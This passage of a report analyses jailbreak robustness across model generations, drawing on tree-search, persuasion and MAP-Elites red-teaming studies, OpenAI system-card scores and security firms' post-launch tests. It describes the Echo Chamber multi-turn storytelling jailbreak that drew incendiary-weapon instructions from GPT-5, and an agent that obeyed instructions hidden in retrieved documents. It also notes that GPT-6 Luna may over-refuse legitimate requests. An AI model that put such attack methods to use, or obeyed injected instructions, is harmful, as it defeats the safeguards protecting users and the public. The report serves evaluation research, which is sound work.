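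A change of scorer further complicated the tree-search results. In the first round, a separate model, Qwen3.7 Max, scored the target's replies during the search, while in the Fable 5.1 round the attacker scored them itself. The scorer steers the search and can end it early. The judges confirmed 60% of the tree-search successes flagged against Fable 5 and 94% of those flagged against Fable 5.1. The 60% rate implies that Qwen3.7 Max flagged about 656 successes against Fable 5, of which about 263 were false alarms.

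A search that stopped at a false alarm could not go on to find a real jailbreak. If all 263 of those searches had continued and succeeded, Fable 5's ASR would have been 8.4%, close to Fable 5.1's 8.75%. That is an extreme assumption, but the scorer could plausibly account for a good part of the rise under tree search.

The persuasion result is more reliable because Franco used the same scorer in both rounds. Only a very large difference between the attackers could by itself explain the rise from 33 successes to 597, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, though the size of the difference can't be determined from this study. Franco suggests testing Fable 5 against the newer attacker but has not done so. For persuasion, the attacker writes its prompts without seeing the target's replies, so an easier check would be to send the stored prompts from the first round to Fable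 5.1, which would remove the difference between attackers.

### How many judges must agree

Franco kept every judge's verdict, so he could recalculate the results for any required number of votes.

| Judges who must call the answer harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
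| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model at every threshold. The regression from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 grows from about twofold when one vote is enough to fivefold when all five are required. Opus 4.8 is slightly less robust than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but more robust when three or more are required. The judges disagreed about many of Opus 4.8's answers and agreed more often about the harmful answers from Fable 5.1.

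The last row depends heavily on one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called 20% of the flagged answers harmful, compared with 58% to 67% for the other four. Whether a vote is unanimous therefore depends mostly on Gemini. Because Gemini usually votes no, the main four-vote rule usually requires all four other judges to agree.

No one has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. In a small sample of Fable 5.1 answers that all five judges called harmful, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. Franco reasonably counts these as jailbreaks. The judges saw only answers the scoring model flagged, so they could remove its false alarms but could not find harmful answers it missed.

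### Four generations of Gemma

Anyone can download and run a Gemma model, so Mitra could test the models without a company's filters. He used the same attack software and the same judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for all four generations.

His method, MAP-Elites, is an evolutionary search that keeps a grid of attacks, with one cell for each combination of strategy, encoding and category of harm. The search starts from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set. In each round it makes 50 new attacks by altering or combining existing ones, sends them to the target and has the judge score the replies. A refusal scores 0, a relevant but harmless answer 0.3 and a harmful, relevant answer 1. A new attack replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. After 200 rounds, the grid holds the best attack found for each combination.

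Mitra's ASR is the share of those surviving attacks that drew a harmful answer, whereas the AI4I study's ASR is a share of all attempts. A run makes about 10,000 attempts and reports only the best result in each cell, so Mitra's percentages measure how many types of attack eventually worked and are not comparable with Franco's. Mitra ran the search three times per model, each time from a different random starting point.

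| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| ASR after the search (average of three runs) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Surviving attacks that the model did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| ASR on the 400 plain requests (one run) | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

All three runs against Gemma 3 gave a higher ASR than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But the size of the rise from Gemma 2 is very uncertain, because runs against Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. Gemma 3's lowest run was 32.9%, so a tester who ran the search once on each model could have found a gap of about two points or about 25.

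The rise came almost entirely from misinformation, which went from 16.7% to 79.6%, and cybercrime, which went from 47.2% to 83.3%. In Gemma 4, cybercrime then fell to 1.9%, but misinformation fell only to 52.8%.

The figures above come from the second version of the paper, dated November 2026, which corrects two errors in the first. The first version counted every answer that was not a refusal, even a harmless one, as a successful attack. This produced a 100% success rate on copyright for every generation, while the corrected rates range from 15.7% to 34.3%. Overall, the four models rank in the same order under both measures.

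The second version reports both measures, so the ASR identity can be applied approximately to the surviving attacks. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the share of these attacks that the model did not refuse rose by 23 points, and the share of its answers that were harmful rose from about 42% to 49%. If the change in refusals is counted first, about 9.7 points of the 14.7-point rise in ASR come from fewer refusals and five from the larger share of harmful answers.

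The other error was in the *p*-values. The first version gave 0.030 and 0.032 for Gemma 3's differences from its neighbours, which would usually count as statistically significant. Mitra had used a permutation test, which measures how often a random regrouping of the results would separate two models as clearly as the real grouping does. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the results completely, so the *p*-value cannot be below 0.10. A rounding fault in the code produced the impossible values. Mitra now makes no claim of statistical significance.

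The test on plain requests is independent evidence of the regression. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to about 45 of the 400 requests, and Gemma 2 to about 21. If the judge's labels are right, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

Those labels are open to some doubt. Mitra had a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model recheck 52 of the highest-scoring answers. Its labels matched 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels, including 18 of 21 on cybercrime and six of nine on misinformation, but only five of ten on copyright. The two judges agreed on 96% of refusals. On whether an answer was harmful, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer has the same label, as here, so the figure probably understates the judge's reliability. If only two-thirds of the misinformation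 labels for Gemma 3 were right, its rate would still be about 53%, roughly three times Gemma 2's uncorrected rate.

Mitra tested one size of model per generation, each larger than the last, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of new training. A larger model may understand a disguised request better and write a more competent harmful answer, which could raise its ASR. But size cannot explain the whole pattern, since Gemma 4 is the largest and did best. Gemma 3 was also the first of the four that could process images, which Mitra offers as a possible cause.

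### Strengths and limits of fresh attacks

Mitra also took the attacks that had survived against each generation and replayed them on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% drew a harmful answer. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to between 4.5% and 6.7% of the replayed attacks, depending on which generation they came from, and Gemma 1 to between 4.7% and 7.9%. A tester using only attacks saved from other generations would have judged the two models about equally robust and missed Gemma 3's weakness. The search found it because it looked for attacks that worked on that particular model.

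Fixed prompts are still useful. In Mitra's test with 400 plain requests, Gemma 3 did worst and Gemma 4 best, although he writes that static benchmarks would miss the rise and fall entirely. Plain requests are also much cheaper to run. Mitra's 12 searches took about four hours each, and Franco abandoned iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

Because attackers improve, last year's ASR for an old model is a poor baseline for this year's successor. The tester has to rerun the old model with the current attacker and scorer, and repeat the search enough times to see how much the results vary. Testers can do this at any time with downloadable models such as Gemma, but with commercial models only while the developer still offers the old version. Anthropic still listed Fable 5 in November 2026.

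## What developers' own safety reports show

A developer can compare a new model with its predecessor before outsiders have access to it. It may publish the results in a system card, which is released with the model and describes its safety tests and safeguards. In OpenAI's cards from GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), three new models have lower overall jailbreak scores than their predecessors: GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5 Instant. Most other comparisons show an improvement or no clear change. These results apply only to OpenAI's models.

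OpenAI says it also uses the tests as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

### How OpenAI compares its models

OpenAI tests plain harmful requests separately from jailbreaks. For plain requests, it uses conversations based on difficult examples from real use. Its existing models had scored almost perfectly on an older test, so it chose cases that they handled badly. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 card, the conversations cover several languages and usually run over many turns. A grading model checks each answer against the company's policy, and the score is the share of answers that don't break it.

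OpenAI originally adapted its jailbreak test from StrongReject, an academic benchmark. The test used fixed prompts, made by inserting known jailbreaks into OpenAI's plain harmful requests, and the same graders. In March 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a harder, adaptive test (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). The attacker now uses strategies from OpenAI's red-teaming and can change its approach during a conversation.

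The adaptive test is also scored more strictly. The tester sets a budget, which is the number of attacks to try, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. If each of 50 independent attacks had a 1% chance of working, the model would pass about 61% of the time, and if the chance were 2%, it would pass about 36% of the time. Grading errors add up in the same way, so if the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, even a perfectly safe model would pass a 50-attack test only about 61% of the time. OpenAI therefore expects its results to vary more at high budgets.

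OpenAI runs its recent jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters used in a product. Outside testers often can't do this. In the AI4I study, for example, it was unclear whether the model or a filter had produced the empty replies.

### Jailbreak scores from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI sells several versions of each model. Instant versions answer quickly, Thinking versions reason at length before answering, and Codex versions are for programming. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, with Sol the largest and Luna the smallest. The table lists the comparisons in which OpenAI gives a score or describes the result.

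| Older → newer model | Test | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 | Known jailbreaks | Comparable |
| GPT-5 Instant (October version) → GPT-5.1 Instant | Known jailbreaks | 85.0% → 97.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking → GPT-5.1 Thinking | Known jailbreaks | On par |
| GPT-5.1 Instant → GPT-5.2 Instant | Known jailbreaks | 97.6% → 87.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking → GPT-5.2 Thinking | Known jailbreaks | 95.9% → 97.5% |
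| GPT-5.1 Thinking → GPT-5.2 Thinking | Adaptive | Large improvement |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max → GPT-5.2-Codex | Known jailbreaks | 96.7% → 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking → GPT-5.4 Thinking | Adaptive | Smaller improvement |
| GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | Adaptive | Decline |
| GPT-5.5 Instant → GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (August versions) | Adaptive | Comparable |

SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes GPT-5's StrongReject scores as comparable with those of o3 and GPT-4o. This fits the Appen study, in which GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on text and worse only on pictures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a better result for the Instant model and no real change for the Thinking model.

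The largest decline in robustness with published figures came a month later, in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. The attack success rate on the Instant model rose from 2.4% to 12.2%. OpenAI investigated the failures and attributed some to the grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity.

OpenAI does not state how many failures were grading errors. If the grader made no errors on GPT-5.1 Instant, about four-fifths of GPT-5.2 Instant's recorded failures would have to be grading errors for there to be no regression. If half were errors, the new model's attack success rate would still be about 6%, two and a half times its predecessor's. A substantial regression is therefore the more likely explanation, especially since OpenAI had little reason to report one that hadn't occurred.

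The size of the drop depends partly on how OpenAI chose the prompts. It removed prompts that all its models, including GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This raises every attack success rate and widens the gap between the two models in percentage points, but it should leave the ratio of their rates about the same.

GPT-5.2 Instant lost most of the previous release's improvement but still did slightly better than the October version of GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on its predecessor in the same test, so whether GPT-5.2 regressed depends on the version.

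Attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.2-Codex as against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (6.7% versus 3.3%). OpenAI considered this acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for conversation, but that doesn't explain why robustness declined.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the most recent overall decline in jailbreak robustness, measured against GPT-5.3 Instant because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI calls the result "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test, and the card's text does not state the size of the drop. GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly higher than its predecessor on plain requests for help with crime, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model can therefore refuse plain criminal requests as reliably as before and still become easier to jailbreak.

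In August, GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, reports that Sol and Luna performed comparably to recent models on the adaptive test. It again warns that any regressions in the results are directional.

### The improvement in GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced another fixed set of jailbreak prompts, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. The prompts came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI later added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the comparison. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

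| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Resistance to high-risk biology attacks fell by half from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, while resistance to severe violence attacks rose by ten percentage points. In both categories, the two models' 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that allow for chance variation, do not overlap. The changes in the other three categories are small enough to be chance. The average across all five went from 28.2% to 29.0%, so an overall score would not have shown the decline in biology.

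That decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because the card does not list how many prompts the attackers wrote against each older model. If they wrote more of the biology prompts against GPT-5.6 Sol than against GPT-5.5 Thinking, Sol would do worse on them even if it were equally robust in general.

A product can also become harder to misuse while its model stays about as easy to jailbreak. The two models resisted almost the same share of cybersecurity attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

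Every GPT-6 model did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all five categories. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement on cybersecurity to new training techniques. The choice of prompts somewhat exaggerates the improvement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores were to be expected.

Astra had a further advantage because its training data included attacks by some of the same attacker models. To check whether its resistance extended to other attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker model it had kept out of training. The published scores combine the two halves, but they still imply a minimum resistance to the unfamiliar attacker. Even if Astra resisted every familiar cybersecurity attack, it must have resisted 83% of the unfamiliar ones to reach 91.5% overall. By the same calculation, it resisted at least 94.6% of the unfamiliar high-risk biology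 attacks. Familiarity with the attackers therefore can't account for most of the improvement.

Astra also did better than earlier models on the adaptive test, which used attackers quite different from those in Astra's training. Together, the two tests are good evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the fixed set overstates the difference.

The evidence for GPT-6 Luna is weaker. OpenAI cautions that some of the model's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones. The table also compares GPT-6 Luna with the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves out its direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna.

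### Plain harmful requests

Scores on plain harmful requests show whether a new model's ordinary refusals have become less reliable. A lower score is not a jailbreak regression, because the user has not tried to get around the model's training.

The early GPT-5 system cards show small changes in both directions. GPT-5 Thinking scored slightly lower than o3 on requests for personal data, and GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hate and sexual content. GPT-5.2 Thinking then improved in 10 of 11 categories and kept a perfect score in the other, extremism. GPT-5.2 Instant improved in five categories, kept a perfect score on personal data and did worse in the other five, including hate, where the score fell from 89.7% to 80.2%. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as on par with or close to GPT-5.2 Thinking.

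The clearest decline on plain requests appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which reports regressions from GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content and self-harm, and less certain ones on graphic violence and help with violent crime. The new model handled requests about nonviolent crime much better.

Two months later, OpenAI tested both models again for the GPT-5.5 Instant card. The table shows both cards' results for five categories, with GPT-5.2 Instant first in each pair.

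| Category | March 2026 card | May 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.6% → 86.6% | 94.0% → 85.7% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% → 89.5% | 93.6% → 88.4% |
| Violent crime | 96.5% → 92.6% | 95.9% → 92.5% |
| Nonviolent crime | 83.2% → 92.1% | 94.7% → 92.7% |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% → 78.1% | 76.6% → 86.7% |

The declines on sexual content, self-harm and violent crime appear in both cards, so they are probably real. In the later card, the large improvement on nonviolent crime became a small decline and the decline on graphic violence became an improvement, so the uncertainty expressed in the March card about graphic violence was justified. Between the two cards, OpenAI renamed and merged some categories, and it may also have changed the prompts, the grader or the models.

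GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower again on graphic violence, falling from 86.7% to 70.3%, and on sexual content, falling from 85.7% to 80.6%. OpenAI found both declines statistically significant using a McNemar test, which compares the models only on the prompts where one passed and the other failed. An apparent drop of nearly eight points on hate was not statistically significant, which suggests that category had few prompts.

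OpenAI reversed both significant declines within two months. When it retested the models for the August card, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 83.6% on sexual content and 60.4% on graphic violence, while the June update scored 97.0% and 82.7%.

A fall in either of these two scores reflects a change in the kind of content a model will write, and is little evidence of whether the model would help someone commit a crime. The policy on graphic violence, for example, covers gratuitously gory content, and OpenAI tests separately for help with violent acts.

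### Which older version to compare

OpenAI compares each new model with the latest version of the old one, which it may have improved since launch. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant on every plain-request test in its system card. It did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content and two tests about users' mental wellbeing.

The choice of comparison matters again for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 91.4% on sexual content, significantly lower than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant but higher than the original version. The same is true of its scores on graphic violence and in simulated conversations about self-harm. The June version is the right comparison for a ChatGPT user in August because Sol replaced it. Comparing the two models as first released would miss the decline.

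OpenAI does not always rerun older models for a new system card. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a hate score of 86.8% for GPT-5.5, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had penalised translations of hateful text, which its policy allows when users request them. The July card for GPT-5.6 gives GPT-5.5 a hate score of 100%, which is higher than the 94.3% reported earlier for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

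OpenAI may have corrected only GPT-5.5's scores. In the July card, seven of GPT-5.5's eight scores on plain requests differ from those in the April card, while the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking are identical. OpenAI seems to have tested GPT-5.5 again and copied the older models' results. If the grader had also penalised GPT-5.4 for translations, that model's score is still too low.

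The new run also gives a rough idea of how much these scores can change without a new model generation. GPT-5.5's scores on violent crime and self-harm each fell by about four points between April and July. A newer version of GPT-5.5 could account for some of the drop, but the drop is still a reason to distrust differences of a few points between one model and the next.

### Benchmark scores and ordinary use

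OpenAI fills its benchmarks with hard cases, so the scores greatly overstate how often a model breaks policy in ordinary use. For a better estimate, it takes past conversations with the current model, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and checks the results automatically.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted about as many violations overall as for GPT-5.5. The predicted share of replies with forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, but only from about 0.05% to 0.07%. The benchmark score for sexual content improved slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%. OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the increase in the simulation could be due to chance. The comparison still shows how a model can do as well as its predecessor on hard cases but worse in everyday conversations.

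These simulations cannot replace jailbreak tests. Few ordinary users try to jailbreak a model, so a weakness that a determined attacker could exploit may hardly affect the overall rate.

### What OpenAI leaves out

The cards do not include the test prompts or the models' answers, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparisons or check the grading. For example, OpenAI attributed some of GPT-5.2 Instant's failures to the grader, but readers could not verify this.

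OpenAI also decides which tests to publish. It had promised to investigate GPT-5.2 Instant's jailbreak regression for future updates. But the GPT-5.3 Instant card contains no jailbreak test, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company had fixed the problem. The GPT-5.5 card has a chart of jailbreak results but no written statement of whether the new model did better or worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

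## Tests by security firms and journalists after launch

Security firms and journalists sometimes publish tests of a new model within a day of its release, and these tests can include things that the developer's own reports leave out. Several appeared to show that a newer model was easier to attack, but most of those either measured something other than jailbreak robustness or had no matching result for the older model.

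### SPLX's scores for GPT-5 and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day, SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reported that the older GPT-4o was more robust. SPLX, which tests AI systems and sells protection for them, ran more than 1,000 attacks under each of three conditions: no system prompt, a basic prompt with generic safety instructions, and a "hardened" prompt produced by one of its own products.

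SPLX scored the models in four categories, where higher scores are better. Security covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, and safety covered harmful content and misuse. Business alignment included refusing tasks outside the chatbot's job and not promoting competitors. Trustworthiness covered false statements, spam and manipulation. The table omits trustworthiness because SPLX gives those scores only for GPT-5.

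| System prompt | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 29 | 82.0 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| None | GPT-5 | 11 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 81 | 52.4 | 94.5 | 72.0 |
| Basic | GPT-5 | 57 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 43.1 |
| Hardened | GPT-4o | 97 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| Hardened | GPT-5 | 55 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 67.3 |

GPT-5 had the lower overall score in all three conditions, but that score is a poor measure of jailbreak robustness because it falls when a chatbot goes off topic as well as when it helps with a crime. Without a system prompt, a model has no assigned job to stay within, which is probably why both models scored near zero on business alignment.

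SPLX also doesn't explain how it weights the categories. When it switched GPT-5 from the basic prompt to the hardened one, security and business alignment improved, trustworthiness stayed at 100 and safety fell by less than six points. The overall score fell from 57 to 55, although a simple average of the four would have risen from 61 to 69.

The safety scores are the most relevant to jailbreaks. With no system prompt, both models did badly and were only 6.5 points apart. The gap widened to 37 points with the basic prompt and 46 with the hardened one. The main difference may therefore be that GPT-5 benefited less from SPLX's instructions, not that its safety training was much weaker. One possible reason is that SPLX had developed its prompts on older models. Four months earlier, it had found that instructions written for GPT-4o protected GPT-4.1 poorly.

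The security scores are harder to believe. With no system prompt, GPT-4o scored 82 and GPT-5 scored 2. GPT-4o then scored 30 points lower with basic safety instructions. A model without a system prompt has no confidential instructions to leak, which could have raised GPT-4o's score of 82, but GPT-5 should have had the same advantage.

SPLX does not give GPT-5's settings, such as how much it could reason before answering, which can affect the results. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 models, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. SPLX's condition without a system prompt also differs from what ChatGPT users get.

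OpenAI did not directly address the comparison with GPT-4o. In CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), a spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject and was continually improving its safeguards. The two models had been about equally robust on that benchmark. Microsoft claimed that its red team had found GPT-5's safety profile to be among the strongest of any OpenAI model.

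Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, suggested to CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably used tests with little relevance to industry. That could explain some of the disagreement, since StrongReject does not test whether a company's chatbot stays on topic, but it does not explain the large gap in SPLX's safety scores. Without the prompts and individual results, SPLX's figures are weak evidence that GPT-5 itself was easier to jailbreak.

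### Jailbreaks of GPT-5 within a day

The security firm NeuralTrust also announced a jailbreak of GPT-5 the day after its release. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, describes an attack that steers a fictional story towards a harmful goal over several messages without stating the goal openly. The model gave instructions for making an incendiary weapon. Jordà reported one success on the one harmful goal he tried, but did not give the number of attempts. SC Media reported that another firm, Tenable, obtained similar instructions with four prompts.

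NeuralTrust did not run a matching test on GPT-5's predecessor, so its result shows a weakness but not a regression. GPT-4o was already vulnerable to the main technique. In NeuralTrust's earlier tests on several models, including GPT-4o, the technique succeeded more than 90% of the time in half the categories of harm and more than 40% of the time in the rest, according to a summary in Auburn University's *Security of AI*, a mailing-list post. GPT-5 could have been much more resistant than GPT-4o and still have failed once.

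Attacks over several messages are still worth testing because a model that resists single-message attacks may not resist them over a longer conversation. In Cisco's test, single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 2.2% against Claude Opus 4.5. With several messages, the rates rose to 24.7% and 11.2%.

### GPT-4.1 in companies' applications

SPLX, then called SplxAI, had also tested GPT-4.1 when OpenAI released it in April 2025 without a safety report. For *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), the company built a financial-advice chatbot with detailed instructions to stay on topic, protect confidential data and resist manipulation. It then ran more than 1,000 attacks in 11 categories against the chatbot, first with GPT-4o as the underlying model and then with GPT-4.1.

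With the same instructions, the chatbot failed more often on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o. SplxAI describes the increase as more than twofold in one place and threefold in another. The testers then edited the instructions to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, but the new model still failed about three times as many tests as GPT-4o.

Much of the difference came from requests outside the chatbot's purpose. GPT-4o carried out about 9% of them and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%. SplxAI's examples include coding, trivia questions and unit conversion. A bank may not want its chatbot to do these things, but they are harmless, so this part of the increase is not a jailbreak regression.

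When the testers rewrote the instructions from scratch, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. The rewrite took four to five hours, one of the researchers said in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. SplxAI did not try the new instructions with GPT-4o, so the older model might still have done better. But the test showed that a company could make its product less secure by changing the model and keeping its old instructions, a problem that OpenAI's tests of a model on its own could miss.

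In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang reports a similar problem at a customer of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. When the customer moved an agent (a system in which a model can use tools) from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the agent's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71%. The agent had followed instructions hidden in documents it retrieved, which Zang attributes to GPT-4.1's more literal instruction-following. This is evidence of weaker resistance to prompt injection, not to jailbreaks.

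Zang doesn't give the number of tests per model. The 94% and 71% pass rates could come from as few as 17 tests each, with 16 passes for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4.1. A difference of four passes could easily be chance. With 100 tests per model, a gap this large would be very unlikely to be chance.

Zang reports that an output filter, tighter control over the agent's tools and a new system prompt fixed the problem. Like SplxAI's rewrite, these measures changed the application, not the model.

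### Claude Opus 4.6 and explicit content

In August 2026, Blasting News' *Anthropic Opus 4.6 aggira i filtri* described a press investigation in which Claude Opus 4.6 complied with all ten direct requests for sexually explicit content, despite Anthropic's restrictions. If the ten requests were independent and typical of their kind, the 95% confidence interval for the model's compliance rate would be about 69% to 100%.

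The investigation gives little evidence about jailbreaks, because the requests were direct. It also doesn't establish a regression. Blasting News adds that Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were vulnerable to jailbreaks, but gives no matching result for Opus 4.5, the model that Opus 4.6 replaced.

At release, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was just as well aligned as Opus 4.5 and had the lowest over-refusal rate of any recent Claude model. Opus 4.6 may have become more willing to write explicit content as it became less likely to refuse harmless requests. Testing this would require giving both models the same explicit requests.

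### 0DIN's counts of working jailbreaks

0DIN, which pays researchers for new jailbreaks, tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. In June 2026, Hall reported that 130 had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, and concluded that Anthropic's models were becoming more secure with each generation. Hall treats the Fable 5 figure as a minimum. Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July.

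0DIN's figures for earlier models do not fit this trend. The table draws on 0DIN's results pages *claude-4-5-opus*, *claude-4-6-opus*, *claude-opus-4-7* and *claude-fable-5*. 0DIN groups the attempts into reports of about 1,400 attempts each for the Opus models and 1,683 for Fable 5.

| Model | Attempts | Successes | ASR | Successes per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 171,368 | 6,111 | 3.6% | 49 |
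| Opus 4.6 | 364,095 | 19,661 | 5.4% | 75 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24,908 | 1,515 | 6.1% | 84 |
| Fable 5 | 5,049 | 33 | 0.7% | 11 |

The known jailbreaks worked about one and a half times as often on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 4.5. A smaller set of results in 0DIN's *claude-opus-4-5* and *claude-opus-4-6* closely matches this, with rates of 3.5% for Opus 4.5 and 5.3% for Opus 4.6. Both reports average exactly 1,382 attempts, so 0DIN probably used the same prompts for both models. This appears to be a real jailbreak regression. Hall's comparison leaves it out by starting with Opus 4.7, which has the highest attack success rate in the table.

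The further rise to Opus 4.7 is less certain. The model's page also gives an average ASR of 11.3%, nearly twice the share of all attempts that succeeded. This could happen if 0DIN gave each scan equal weight in the average and a small scan had an unusually high success rate. The average of 84 successes per report is also well below Hall's count of 130.

The large fall to Fable 5 may overstate the model's improvement. 0DIN rewards researchers for prompts that score at least 70% against any model it covers, so its catalogue favours prompts that worked on the models available when researchers submitted them. This gives newer models an advantage. It would normally make Opus 4.6 look better than Opus 4.5 too, so the rise between them is notable unless researchers submitted many of the prompts after Opus 4.6 came out.

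Fable 5's safety classifiers could explain another part of the fall, because 0DIN's figures do not separate attacks the classifiers blocked from attacks the model itself resisted.

### Commercial interest and publicity

Press coverage made SPLX's results seem more conclusive than they were. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 without a system prompt failed 89% of the time, apparently by subtracting the model's overall score of 11 from 100. This figure would be correct only if the score were the percentage of attacks resisted, which SPLX does not claim, and even then many of the failures would not be jailbreaks.

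SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reported SPLX's scores and NeuralTrust's single successful jailbreak under one headline and included no reply from OpenAI. United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release* used the scores with SPLX's hardened prompt (97 for GPT-4o and 55 for GPT-5) to suggest that better reasoning can make models harder to control, but one company's test of two models cannot support such a general conclusion.

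SPLX had a commercial reason to publish both the poor scores without a system prompt and the better ones with its own product, and its page ends by offering readers a free test. It claims that its hardened prompt brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", although GPT-5's safety score was lower with that prompt than with the basic one. The measurements may still be correct, but SPLX's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent repeat.

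Published tests probably overrepresent failures, because a firm that finds nothing wrong with a new model usually has less to announce. Good news can also attract customers, though, and Hall's post advertises 0DIN's scanning software while praising Anthropic's progress. Outsiders cannot easily check the published tests. SplxAI, for example, treats its full list of attacks on GPT-4.1 as intellectual property, so another tester could not rerun its comparison.

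## Voice and real-time audio

Most of the tests described so far used typed text, and safety training that works on text may not work as well on audio. Speaking a request instead of typing it seems to change the success rate of jailbreaks only slightly, but in one study GPT-4o became clearly easier to jailbreak when the attacker also chose how the words were spoken. Developers' comparisons of new voice modes with old ones mostly show improvement. ChatGPT's voice mode ran on an older model than its text mode until July 2026, which is evidence about its ability but not about its resistance to jailbreaks.

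### How voice systems process speech

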